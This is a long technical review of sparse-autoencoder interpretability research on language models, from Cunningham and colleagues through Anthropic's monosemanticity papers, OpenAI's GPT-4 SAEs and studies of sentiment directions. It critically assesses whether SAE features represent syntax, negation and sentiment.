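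A very small number of SAE features accounted for most of the relevant difference. SAEs with a stronger L1 penalty needed far fewer features, but they could not fully restore the model's original behaviour. This is because even copying every feature only replaces the reconstruction of the corrupted activation with that of the original, leaving the corrupted activation's reconstruction error in place. The result differs from the original activation by ē − e, where ē and e are the reconstruction errors in the corrupted and original runs. PCA avoids this error because its full set of directions reconstructs every activation exactly.

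The SAE gives a shorter list of causes than PCA, but only PCA's list is complete. The shorter list is useful only if its features are intelligible, and Cunningham and colleagues do not say what they represent. The result does not establish that the features are syntactic. An indirect object is a grammatical role, but a model could solve the task without representing that role, by finding the two names and choosing the one that appears only once. Cunningham and colleagues expected the result to extend to similar tasks because their SAEs were not trained on IOI in particular, but they left this for others to confirm.

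### The apostrophe feature

Cunningham and colleagues examined single features most closely in the paper's case studies, where they asked which tokens activate a feature, how ablating it changes the output, and which features in earlier layers activate it.

Their main example is feature 556, which responds to apostrophes. They found it by running the model on a sentence with apostrophes and listing the features most active on the last apostrophe. The most active one mainly read an unusually large coordinate of the residual stream. The second responded to the apostrophe after "O", as in "O'Brien" and "O'clock", and the third was feature 556.

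Feature 556 fires almost entirely on apostrophes at high strengths but also on other punctuation at low strengths, so the paper's claim that it activates only on apostrophes is slightly too strong. The paper compares the feature with a coordinate of the residual stream that it reads from. Apostrophes made up a large share of that coordinate's highest values but only a very small share of its middle and low ones.

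To ablate the feature, the researchers lowered the activation along its direction only until the feature switched off. The token whose score fell most was "s", which follows the apostrophe in possessives and in words like "let's". This supports the view that the model uses this direction to predict "s". However, about 12,000 scores fell, and the paper's chart omits the small changes for readability. Since the case depends on "s" standing out, it would help to know how far its score fell compared with the rest.

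The feature has low recall as a detector of apostrophes in general, because separate features cover the apostrophe in "I'll", "we'll" and "they'll" and the one in "don't", "won't" and "wouldn't". This division makes sense for a model that predicts the next token, since the apostrophe is followed by "ll" in the first group, "t" in the second and "s" in a possessive. It also suggests that the features track the next token at least as much as the apostrophe itself.

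### Tracing a closing bracket

In the last layer of Pythia-70M, Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that fires on tokens inside round brackets and makes a closing bracket more likely. When they converted its direction directly into scores for the tokens in the vocabulary, the highest-scoring tokens were all variants of the closing bracket.

To find out what makes the closing-bracket feature fire, the researchers recorded its maximum strength M and sampled 20 passages where its strength was between M/2 and M. They then ablated each feature of the previous layer in turn, reran the model, and ranked those features by how much the bracket feature weakened. They repeated this for the highest-ranked features, layer by layer, to build a tree of causes. In their LessWrong summary, they describe the earlier layers as computing all the reasons one might predict a closing bracket, including dates,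 acronyms and certain kinds of phrase. Many features in the tree are similar from layer to layer, both in what they respond to and in their direction, as one might expect if the residual stream carries information forward with little change.

The team also tried to find such links without running the model. They multiplied layer 4 features by the MLP's weights and looked for layer 5 features pointing the same way, but found no meaningful connections. The non-linear step inside the MLP is probably part of the reason, since it makes one feature's effect depend on what else is active. The links in the tree therefore hold for the passages tested, all from the upper half of the feature's activation range, and may be different where the feature fires weakly.

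### Syntax, negation and sentiment

The bracket feature is the paper's best evidence on syntax. A closing bracket depends on an opening one that may be many tokens earlier, so predicting it takes some memory of structure. But a model can also do well without tracking which brackets are open, for example by learning that a year after an opening bracket is often followed by a closing one. Nested brackets would help show whether the feature tracks structure. In "(see Smith (2001) for details", one bracket is still open at "details", so a feature that tracks structure should still be active there. Cunningham and colleagues do not report a test of this kind, or the feature's precision and recall on bracketed text.

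Other features in the paper respond to full stops, line breaks, the word "the", and "if" in computer code. These tokens all have grammatical uses, but each feature covers only one token or a narrow set. A feature for determiners, the class of words that includes "the", would also have to fire on "a" and "this". The paper has no experiments on subject-verb agreement, parts of speech or the relation between a verb and its object.

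The feature closest to negation is the one for the apostrophe in "don't", "won't" and "wouldn't". Cunningham and colleagues present it as an example of how different features respond to apostrophes in different contexts, and do not claim that it represents negation. At the apostrophe, the model has not yet processed the "t", so the feature may represent a negated verb that the model already predicts, or only that the next letter is likely to be "t".

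Minimal pairs could test whether the feature represents negation or a group of contractions. If it represented negation, it should also fire somewhere in "I do not know" and "I never knew", which have no apostrophes, but not in "Why don't we eat?", which is a suggestion and denies nothing. Without such tests, the evidence supports only a feature for a group of contractions.

The paper also shows a feature for the letters "dis", which fires in both "disordered" and "disclosed". The prefix has a negative meaning only in "disordered", so the feature seems to respond to the spelling. Someone who looked only at "disordered" and similar words could easily have labelled it a negation feature.

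The text of the October 2023 version, including its appendices, mentions no sentiment feature. This is weak evidence about what the SAEs learned, since the paper describes only a handful of features and the team was not looking for sentiment. The published case studies mostly concern single tokens, but SAEs on Pythia could also pick up properties of a longer passage. The LessWrong summary mentions features that respond to medical, biological and German text, and to text from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. This matters because sentiment usually belongs to a phrase or a whole passage, so a method that found only features for particular tokens would be a poor way to find it.

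### What the dictionaries left out

Cunningham and colleagues say in their LessWrong summary that they had not found all the features. To measure how much was missing, they replaced the activations at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with their reconstructions and ran the rest of the model. Its perplexity on the Pile rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and can be thought of as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. The rise corresponds to an extra loss of ln(40/25), or about 0.47 per token. The reconstructions therefore lacked some information the model needs for its predictions, possibly including information about sentiment, negation or syntax.

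One remedy they proposed was to train the SAE to preserve the model's output instead of minimising the reconstruction error. The summary reports, with caveats, unpublished preliminary results for this method on layer 4 of GPT-2 small, where perplexity rose by only 2.6 points. This allows only a rough comparison with the 15-point rise on Pythia, because the model, layer and text were all different.

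MLP layers were more difficult. Many of the features learned there were still easier to describe than neurons, but many others were dead, meaning they never fired on any of the text. In some dictionaries with twice as many features as the layer has neurons, fewer than half the features were active enough to score, which left fewer usable features than neurons. The early layers were an exception. Dead features appeared even with the L1 penalty set to zero, so the penalty cannot have been the only cause. Cunningham and colleagues suspected the layer's non-linear step, which leaves much of the activation space unused, so a feature can get stuck in a direction where activations rarely occur. Using separate directions for detecting features and reconstructing activations kept more features alive. On the residual stream, with a suitable penalty, dictionaries could grow to at least four times the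 number of dimensions before features began to die.

Later SAEs were much larger. In 2024, Gao and colleagues developed a training method that left very few dead features even in extremely wide dictionaries. Researchers still use Pythia-70M as a test model, and *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) studies its residual stream with a public SAE of 32,768 features, 64 times the stream's number of dimensions.

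## The claim that features have one meaning, 2023 to 2024

Cunningham and colleagues had shown that SAE features are easier to describe than several other kinds of direction in a small language model. Less than three weeks later, on 4 October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic made a much more detailed case for single features. They mainly claimed that SAE features are significantly more monosemantic than neurons. Later papers often cite this work for the stronger claim that features are the units a model computes with.

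### A layer of 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with one attention block and one MLP layer, which they had trained on 100 billion tokens from the Pile. Their SAEs decomposed the outputs of the 512 neurons in the MLP layer. Some later accounts wrongly describe the SAEs as decomposing the model's 128-dimensional residual stream.

The choice of layer matters for two reasons. Neurons are an obvious alternative to features, so researchers can compare the two directly. Also, only the final conversion to logits follows this MLP layer, so a feature's effect on each token's score is nearly proportional to the feature's strength, and researchers can estimate that effect from the weights. Bricken and colleagues thought the results might not carry over to deeper models, because a layer with nearly linear effects is a favourable place to look for meaningful directions.

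They trained the SAEs on 8 billion activations, at least 160 times as many as Cunningham and colleagues used, and thought that more data made the features sharper. Of the 4,096 features in the dictionary they studied most closely, 168 did not fire on any of 100 million tokens, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. They excluded both groups, so the results below cover the remaining 3,636 features.

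Bricken and colleagues also found that the direction that best detects a feature differs from the one that best rebuilds the activation. When several features have similar rebuilding directions, their detecting directions tilt away from one another, which helps the SAE tell them apart. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher whose comments appeared with the paper, trained an SAE on another one-layer model and found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between the two directions. Cunningham and colleagues had expected them to be nearly the same.

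### Why sparse neurons can still be polysemantic

Instead of training an SAE, one could build a language model whose neurons are monosemantic from the start. Bricken and colleagues tried this by making neurons fire rarely, going as far as models in which only one neuron is active at a time. Such models have no superposition, yet their neurons still responded to several unrelated things, which suggests that superposition is not the only cause of polysemantic neurons.

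The one-neuron example from the start of this report explains why. All the neuron can do is divide the four equally likely cases into a group of m and a group of 4 − m. The best the model can then do is spread its probability evenly over the tokens of the group, which gives an average loss of:

(m/4) ln m + ((4 − m)/4) ln(4 − m)

This is lower for a mixed neuron (m = 2) than for a clean one (m = 1), so training to predict the next token favours the mixed neuron.

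An SAE could in principle have the same problem, since it is also a network trained to be sparse, but it minimises squared error. Suppose the neuron's task were to rebuild a list of four numbers, with a 1 for the case that is present and 0 for the others. The clean neuron and the mixed one would both have an average squared error of 0.5, so mixing would no longer have an advantage. This removes one pressure against monosemantic features but does not guarantee them.

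### Four features under test

The Arabic feature, whose precision and recall came up earlier, shows how Bricken and colleagues tested a feature. They needed an automatic test for Arabic that did not depend on the SAE, and used:

log( P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) )

Here s is a short string of tokens, and the score is high when s is much more likely in Arabic script than in the training text as a whole. The precision and correlation reported earlier come from comparing this score with the feature's strength on millions of tokens.

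To test the feature's downstream effect, they first calculated from the weights how it changes the score of every token. Most of the effects are close to zero, but a small, separate group of tokens is strongly promoted, mainly Arabic characters and the pieces from which the tokenizer builds them. They then ablated the feature on real text, which made the predictions of Arabic tokens worse. The only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. When they held the feature at its maximum, the model produced text that fitted the label. The feature passes all three tests, though its recall is incomplete.

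The Arabic script feature is worth studying partly because no single neuron appears to do the same job. Bricken and colleagues searched the 20 examples that activated each neuron most strongly and found only one Arabic example, for one neuron. The neuron whose activity correlates best with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The feature's direction is spread over many neurons, 27 of which have weights of at least 0.1 in absolute value. Someone inspecting the neurons one at a time would probably have missed that the model represents Arabic script.

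They repeated the procedure for DNA sequences, Hebrew, and base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. They also looked for a counterpart to each feature in a second transformer, which they had trained on the same text from a different random start.

| Feature | Correlation with automatic test | Correlation with closest feature in second model |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
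| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Hebrew | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

The low figure for base64 is due as much to the test as to the feature, because the test also counts hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature. The DNA test has the opposite fault. It misses sequences containing spaces, which the feature detects correctly. Reliable tests are hard to write even for properties defined by a fixed set of characters.

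Bricken and colleagues say they picked these features because they are easy to analyse. All four concern which characters appear in the text. A similar test for negation would need a rule for deciding which words are negated, and one for sentiment would need human judgements or another model.

### Rating features against neurons

To test whether ordinary features are as clear as the chosen ones, one author rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He saw examples from the whole range of activation strengths, because many neurons look monosemantic if one reads only their strongest examples. He gave each a score of up to 14, based on how confident he was in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the text and the promoted tokens. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis about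 what the neuron responded to.

Claude 2, a language model, then described the features and neurons and predicted their activity on new text. Its predictions were clearly better for features. In another test, it judged from the description whether a feature or neuron promotes a given token. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

The comparison used a single human rater, who belonged to the team, and left out the 11% of features that rarely or never fired. The automatic scores also depend on how the text is sampled. When Bricken and colleagues weighted the examples by how common they are in real text, many features scored close to zero, while the scores of neurons changed less. Most features are inactive on nearly all text, so under this weighting even a few false positives greatly lower a description's score. Still, the gap between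 12 and 0 is too large to be explained by these problems.

A control experiment raised a more serious difficulty. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix, which destroys what the transformer has learned, and trained an SAE on the scrambled model's activations. The median automatic score for descriptions of its features was higher than for the real model. Many of the scrambled model's features fire on every instance of one token, such as "file" or "span", which makes them trivial to describe. Among features not tied to one token, the real model's scored better, and the scrambled model's scored about as badly as neurons.

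The human rater also preferred the real model, partly because his scale counted effects on next-token predictions, which make no sense in a scrambled model. So an easily described feature may reflect only which tokens occur in the text. In syntax, for example, a feature that fires on every "the" would get an excellent score for a property that is visible in the input. Evidence that the network learned something about a property has to come from richer features and their effects on the output.

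### How much the features leave out

Clear features could still cover only a small part of what the MLP layer does. To estimate the share they cover, Bricken and colleagues measured the model's loss in three conditions: as normal (L), with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the layer's output (L_SAE), and with the layer's output set to zero (L₀). The share of the loss recovered is:

(L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L)

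It was 79% for the dictionary of 4,096 features. With 131,072 features it reached 94.5%.

Setting a layer to zero does so much damage that almost any replacement looks good by comparison. Bricken and colleagues therefore considered the 79% an overestimate, and mention informal experiments in which a transformer trained with a much smaller MLP layer did similarly well. In later work at OpenAI, Gao and colleagues report that their largest SAE recovers 98.2% of the loss by this measure, but that substituting it into GPT-4 harms the model as much as cutting its training compute by 90%. Their baseline zeroes the whole residual stream, which is even more damaging, so the 98.2% cannot be compared directly with the 79%.

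The percentage of loss recovered doesn't measure how well the features are understood. A dictionary could recover most of the loss through features that nobody can interpret, or through weak activations, where features are least specific.

### Feature splitting

Researchers choose how many features a dictionary has, and that number affects which features appear. The dictionary with 512 features has one for base64, which fires throughout base64 strings. The dictionary with 4,096 has three. Bricken and colleagues found that one of these fires more on letters and another fires more on digits. The third puzzled them until they decoded the strings and saw that it responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text. The dictionary with 16,384 features has many more base64 features. They call this division of one feature into several "feature splitting".

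The split between letters and digits reflects how the tokenizer works. It merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is never followed by another digit. The digit feature therefore promotes the same tokens as the letter feature, except for digits. The finer features capture this real regularity, which the single base64 feature obscures.

Features for function words also split. In the smallest dictionary, a feature for "the" in mathematical prose promotes general words such as "denominator" and "theorem". Larger dictionaries have one feature for "the" in machine learning, which promotes "dataset" and "classifier", and another for "the" in abstract algebra, which promotes "quotient" and "subgroup". One of the larger dictionaries has more than a hundred features that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts.

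One possible reason a model would have a single feature for "the" in physics, instead of combining a feature for "the" with another for physics, is that the sparsity penalty favors one active feature over two. Bricken and colleagues thought that the single feature also helps the model predict the next token. In a one-layer model, the effects of two separate features on the logits add up, so one would promote whatever tends to follow "the" and the other whatever tends to occur in physics. A single feature can promote exactly the nouns that follow "the" in physics, which makes the prediction sharper.

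*Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) conjectured that there is an ideal set of fine-grained features, many of them close together, and that a small dictionary summarises each cluster with one broader feature. The features don't form a strict hierarchy, since they can merge as well as split from one dictionary to the next. The paper also considered that some properties may vary along a continuous surface instead of a single direction. In that case, features could keep splitting indefinitely as dictionaries grow, and there would be no correct number of features.

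For a linguistic property, this means that "the model has a feature for negation" is incomplete without the size of the dictionary. A small dictionary might have one broad feature, and a large one might have dozens, for "not" in legal text, "not" in apologies and so on. Each of these would have high precision and very low recall. (Feature absorption is a further complication.)

### Universality

If two separately trained models develop the same features, those features are less likely to be accidents of one model or one SAE. Bricken and colleagues call this universality. For each feature in the first transformer, they found the feature in the second whose activity on the same text was most similar. The median correlation was 0.72 for features and 0.46 for neurons. Features had an advantage because each had about 4,000 candidate matches, while each neuron had 512, but two rarely active features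 are unlikely to reach 0.72 by luck.

This is a limited form of universality, because the two transformers had the same architecture and training text. Bricken and colleagues found some support for a broader form in earlier reports of similar units in other models, such as units for base64, German and capitalised titles.

Nanda's replication shows that a direction can recur across training runs and still have no known meaning. More than half the features in his SAE fired very rarely, and nearly all of these had almost the same detecting direction. The direction appeared again when he trained with other random seeds, which suggested to him that it was a real property of the model, but he could not work out what it represented. Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar group of very rare features and thought it was an artefact of SAE training.

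### Features in Claude 3 Sonnet

These results might have held only for a very small model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic had released two months earlier. (They published the paper on 21 May 2024, although some later papers date it 2026.) This time they used the residual stream, halfway through the model, where they expected abstract features. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In the largest, 65% of the features were dead, leaving roughly 12 million. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance of the activations.

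Counting characters no longer worked as a test of meaning because the features were too abstract. For four features with simple labels, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 activating passages fitted each label. The passages that most strongly activated the Golden Gate Bridge feature almost all referred to the bridge, while weaker activations included other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. The other three features, for brain sciences, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure, were also less specific when they activated weakly.

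Templeton and colleagues say they struggled to measure recall because it requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept. As one check, they found that the bridge feature was, on average, the most active feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

The most carefully tested label is that of a feature for errors in computer code. The feature fired on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in Python, and on similar mistakes in two other programming languages. It did not fire on typing errors in English prose, so it isn't a general detector of misspellings. It also fired on correctly spelled code that divides by zero, which shows that it responds to more than misspellings in code. Like minimal pairs in grammar, these tests vary one aspect of the input at a time.

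In steering experiments, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when the bridge feature was held at ten times its highest observed value. Raising the code-error feature on correct code made the model invent an error message, and setting it to a large negative value on faulty code made the model predict the output that the corrected program would give. These opposite effects both fit the feature's label, which is better evidence for the label than a change of topic would be.

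To steer the model, Templeton and colleagues usually had to set features above the highest activation they reach on real text. At about 100 times that maximum, the model repeated itself or produced nonsense. The researchers suspect large values are needed because related features are normally active together, while steering changes only one. If so, a single feature represents only part of the concept its label names.

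The researchers also tried steering without an SAE, by subtracting the average activation on one or two negative examples from the average on one or two positive ones. This simpler method worked in two of seven cases where steering with an SAE feature had succeeded. The researchers point out that choosing cases where the SAE had succeeded favours the SAE, and that the simpler method might do better with more examples.

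The comparison with neurons gave the same result as in the one-layer model. For 82% of a random sample of features, no neuron in any earlier layer correlated with the feature above 0.3. In automatic ratings of 100 random features and 100 random neurons, the features again scored clearly higher.

Features also split again in larger dictionaries. A San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The largest dictionary was still far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it occurs in text. As a rule of thumb, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features.

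Negation and sentiment are so common that a dictionary of this size is unlikely to miss them because of rarity. A large SAE is more likely to split each one into several narrower features, since it has room for them. The model may also represent a property that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which the model could identify by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state".

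### Sentiment as a benchmark for GPT-4

Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, and only 7% of the features were dead. They also took a new approach to deciding what a good dictionary should contain, drawing up 61 classification tasks for properties, such as sentiment, that they expected a good SAE to find. One of the tasks uses Amazon reviews, the kind of text in which Radford and colleagues had found their sentiment unit.

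For each task, they fitted a simple classifier to every feature separately and kept the best one:

min over i, w, b of the average of −[ y ln σ(w zᵢ + b) + (1 − y) ln(1 − σ(w zᵢ + b)) ]

Here y is the correct label, 0 or 1, zᵢ is the value of feature i, and σ turns a number into a probability. A low result means one feature is enough to separate the two classes. In GPT-4, the average result over all tasks improved as the SAE trained, although its training didn't use the labels. The average was also better than when the same measure was applied to single coordinates of the residual stream.

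This does not show that GPT-4 has a monosemantic sentiment feature. The value zᵢ is measured before the SAE sets inactive features to zero, so a feature can score well without ever being active on the text. The method also picks the best of up to 16 million features without checking what else that feature responds to. Gao and colleagues call the measure noisy and say it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. They add that a large fraction of the activations they sampled at random, especially in GPT-4, were not yet monosemantic enough.

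### More monosemantic, or the model's own units

The blind ratings, the automatic ratings and the results on Claude 3 Sonnet all support the claim that features are more monosemantic than neurons, and the gap is large. This is a weaker claim than that each feature has only one meaning. Bricken and colleagues did not believe that their own features were completely monosemantic. They suspected that some unrelated meanings remained hidden among the weak activations.

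The strong claim is that features are the units the model computes with. The interventions support this claim, because the SAE was trained only on activations, without information about how later parts of the model use them. But an ablation with the expected effect shows only that a direction matters, and doesn't prove that it is one of these units. Ablating a direction at a slight angle to a real unit, or a blend of two real units, would often have much the same effect. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a slight angle of this kind may explain why weak activations fit the labels less well.

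Feature splitting is the harder problem for the strong claim. If one dictionary has one base64 feature, another has three and a third has many more, it is unclear which dictionary's features match the model's own units. The conjectured ideal set of fine-grained features would answer this, but nobody had such a set to compare with.

Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are just "a convenient post-hoc description". They called their position agnostic, but added that universality suggests features exist in some sense beyond individual models. Templeton and colleagues found the theory of features and superposition useful in practice but not well tested, and noted that SAE training optimises a stand-in for interpretability, with no correct answer to check against. Papers that cite either work as proof that features are a model's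 true units go further than the researchers did.

### Features for sentiment, negation and grammar

Few of the features described in these papers concern the properties followed in this report.

| Property | Feature | Source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Sadness | Templeton and colleagues | Strongest examples, ablation on one prompt |
| Sentiment | Sycophantic praise | Templeton and colleagues | Strongest examples, steering |
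| Sentiment | Sarcastic praise | Templeton and colleagues | Strongest examples |
| Sentiment | Exaggerated praise, especially in advertisements | Templeton and colleagues | Short description |
| Grammar | "The" in mathematical text | Bricken and colleagues | Activating tokens, effect on next-token scores |
| Grammar | "Be" in "want to be" | Templeton and colleagues | Strongest examples |
| Punctuation | Text inside quotation marks, in GPT-2 small | Gao and colleagues | Informal inspection |
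| Negation | None | | |

The sadness feature has the best causal evidence. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a text in which John says that he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels", and ablated each active feature to measure how much it raised the prediction of "sad" relative to "happy". The two features with the largest effects were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. The word "sad" does not appear in the prompt, so the model had apparently inferred John's mood by the middle layer. This evidence comes from one prompt and covers one emotion. A feature for negative sentiment in general would also have to respond to anger, disgust and complaints.

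Sarcastic praise uses positive words to express a negative meaning, so a feature that tracked only positive words could not single it out. The published examples, such as a request for more of someone's "amazing market insight", look sarcastic, but without a comparison against sincere praise in similar words, they don't show how reliably the feature separates the two. In the one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues found nothing clearly comparable to the emotion neurons that other researchers had reported in a model trained on images and text.

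The mathematical "the" feature is the closest to a grammatical category. It fires most strongly on "the", but also on "this" and on adjectives such as "special", and it makes nouns and adjectives more likely to come next. Each of these tokens belongs to a noun phrase whose noun has not yet appeared. But the feature fires only in mathematical prose, and larger dictionaries split it mainly by subject matter, which moves them away from a general feature for noun phrases.

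Gao and colleagues noticed a quotation feature in GPT-2 small that is relevant to the question left open by Cunningham and colleagues' bracket feature. It is especially active inside two nested sets of quotation marks and promotes tokens that close both sets at once. This suggests that the feature tracks which quotations are open, but they report it only informally, without figures for precision or recall.

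The "be" feature was among the most active on the prompt about John, but the researchers learned little from it about why the model predicted "sad". On that prompt and one other, the correlation between a feature's activation strength and the effect of ablating it was only 0.12. A feature for a grammatical pattern can be very active without contributing much to the prediction being studied, though it may well matter for other predictions, such as which word class comes next.

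None of the three papers describes a negation feature. The closest is a unit for "don't stop" and "can't stop", which Gao and colleagues take from earlier OpenAI work and use only to criticise a scoring method.

The shortage of grammatical features partly reflects what the researchers were looking for. Templeton and colleagues note that the most active features on a prompt often relate to syntax, punctuation or specific words, and they compare sets of prompts to filter such features out. They do show a group of syntax features, but these are for Python code.

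## Sentiment features, 2023 to 2026

The SAE papers of 2023 and 2024 described features for sadness and for several kinds of praise, but none for sentiment in general. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (October 2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues started with sentiment and looked for a direction in the residual stream that represents it, without training an SAE.

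### Five ways to find a direction

Tigges and colleagues wrote artificial film reviews from a template, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". They recorded the activation at each adjective and calculated a direction in five ways:

- mean difference, the average positive activation minus the average negative one;
- k-means, which sorts the activations into two clusters without labels, and takes the line between their centres;
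- PCA, which takes the direction along which the activations vary most, also without labels;
- logistic regression, which uses the weights of a classifier trained to separate the two groups;
- distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for the direction whose value, when swapped between positive and negative prompts, shifts the model's answer most.

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosine similarity between any two of the sentiment directions found by the five methods was between 0.73 and 0.99. Their cosine similarity with a random direction was at most 0.02. The researchers concluded that all five methods had found noisy versions of the same direction.

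They then tested whether the direction affects the model's answers, using a form of activation patching that changes only one direction:

x′ = x + (s·u − x·u)u

x is the activation being edited, s is the matching activation from a prompt with the opposite sentiment, and u is the sentiment direction, scaled to length one. The table gives the share of answers that this swap reversed in Pythia-1.4B, at whichever layer worked best. SST is the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of human-labeled phrases from real film reviews.

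| Direction | Artificial reviews | SST |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| DAS | 100% | 53.5% |
| Random | 0% | 0.6% |

The directions are similar but not interchangeable, since DAS reversed at least three times as many answers on real reviews as any other method. DAS has an advantage because it trains on the same kind of swap that the test uses, and Tigges and colleagues warn that it can overfit. But overfitting cannot fully explain the result, because DAS was trained on artificial reviews and still did best on real ones.

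### Ablation and the role of commas

To measure how much a model relies on the sentiment direction, Tigges and colleagues removed it from every token at every layer of Pythia-2.8B and had the model classify SST reviews. They used only reviews that contained a comma and that the model had already classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. It fell to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%. The 2023 abstract reports the fall as a loss of 76% of above-chance accuracy (38 of 50 percentage points). *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Hollinsworth, Tigges and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the study, gives the plain percentages.

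Ablating the direction only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%, a drop almost half as large as the one from ablating it everywhere. The gap between the logits for "Positive" and "Negative" shrank by 18% with ablation at commas and by 71% with ablation everywhere, so by this measure commas account for only about a quarter of the effect.

Language models can store the sentiment of a phrase in the activation at a neutral token after it, such as a comma, and use it at later tokens. Tigges and colleagues call this summarization. They tested it on short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them, and the model has to predict how one of them feels about an invitation. Replacing the activations at the preference phrase with those from the opposite preference, while leaving the comma activations unchanged, reduced the gap between the right and wrong answers by 38%, and replacing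 only the comma activations reduced it by 37%.

The summaries matter more over longer distances. In a version of the stories with full stops, the full stop had 0.29 times the effect of the phrase before it. This ratio rose to 1.15 when 22 tokens of irrelevant text followed each preference.

Summarization, in which a model stores the sentiment of a phrase at a later token such as a comma, makes it harder to score an SAE feature for sentiment. If researchers label only words such as "great" as positive, a feature that also fires on the comma after "a great cast" will appear to have false positives, even though the model may use sentiment information there. Reading only the last token can instead miss information stored earlier. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025), which used simple classifiers to study LLaMA models, reports that the last token is not consistently the most informative about sentiment.

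### One axis or two directions

The direction has positive sentiment at one end and negative at the other, but Tigges and colleagues doubted whether the model really has a single two-sided axis. It might have one direction for positive sentiment and another for negative, and their methods might have found the difference between the two. They also found a direction for emotionally charged words of either kind. If x is this direction and y is the sentiment axis, then:

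p = x + y and n = x − y

The direction p represents positive sentiment, and n represents negative sentiment. Since y equals (p − n)/2, the two descriptions cover the same space. Tigges and colleagues therefore considered the distinction not well defined.

Swapping positive and negative prompts cannot show whether a model represents sentiment along one axis or in two separate directions, because the change from the negative activation n to the positive activation p is 2y in both cases. Comparisons with neutral text would be more informative. If positive and negative words differ from neutral ones only along y, a single axis is the simpler description. If both also shift the same way along x, two directions may be the more natural description.

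Tigges and colleagues also suspected that sentiment might split into more specific features, and that they had found only what several sentiment tasks share. Later studies give mixed support for a single axis. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports an axis of valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant something is, derived from the average activations for nine emotions without labelling any as positive or negative. The averages differed most along this axis. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), however, the valence axis of the model Apertus-8B was relatively unstable from layer to layer. Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, found that sentiment directions capture patterns that generalise, but that representing sentiment as a straight line is only an approximation.

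### Features that can go negative

Whether sentiment has one axis or two matters for SAEs because feature activations in the ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU designs normally cannot fall below zero. If v is a position on a good-bad axis, one feature can represent only max(v, 0), and a second feature pointing the opposite way has to represent max(−v, 0). The positive feature is therefore zero on both terrible and neutral reviews.

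Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, propose an SAE that keeps the k values furthest from zero, positive or negative. With k = 2 and values of 3, −2.5, 1 and 0.2, TopK keeps 3 and 1, while AbsTopK keeps 3 and −2.5. A single feature can then represent both ends of an axis. In their example, a feature is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. They name sentiment as another two-sided property but do not show a sentiment feature.

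Zhu and colleagues trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-4B. AbsTopK reconstructed activations more accurately than the other two at most levels of sparsity. The researchers also tested whether ablating a few features stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant property it has learned to use, such as a person's gender when predicting profession. AbsTopK scored highest on all eight combinations of model and layer. In one layer of Qwen3-4B, it scored 0.35, compared with 0.26 for TopK and 0.28 for JumpReLU.

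The results were less uniform when a classifier had to identify sentiment and other properties from a few features. AbsTopK came first in six of the eight cases and last in the other two. These scores are averages over 35 tasks, so they do not show whether AbsTopK helps with sentiment specifically.

The comparison also somewhat favours AbsTopK, because all the dictionaries had the same number of features. A dictionary whose features can take either sign can represent as much as one with twice as many one-sided features arranged in opposite pairs. Part of the gain in reconstruction may come from this extra capacity.

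A signed feature, which treats the two ends of a direction as one feature, could also combine unrelated properties. As in the earlier superposition example, a network can use the two ends for properties that rarely occur together but are not opposites in meaning. A one-sided SAE would correctly separate them. To show that a signed feature represents sentiment, researchers would have to test both ends.

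Steering alone does not show whether a feature is two-sided. Researchers can set an ordinary one-sided feature to a negative value, as Anthropic's team did with the code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. The model may then behave in the opposite way, even though the feature never takes negative values on real text.

### Which emotions are harder

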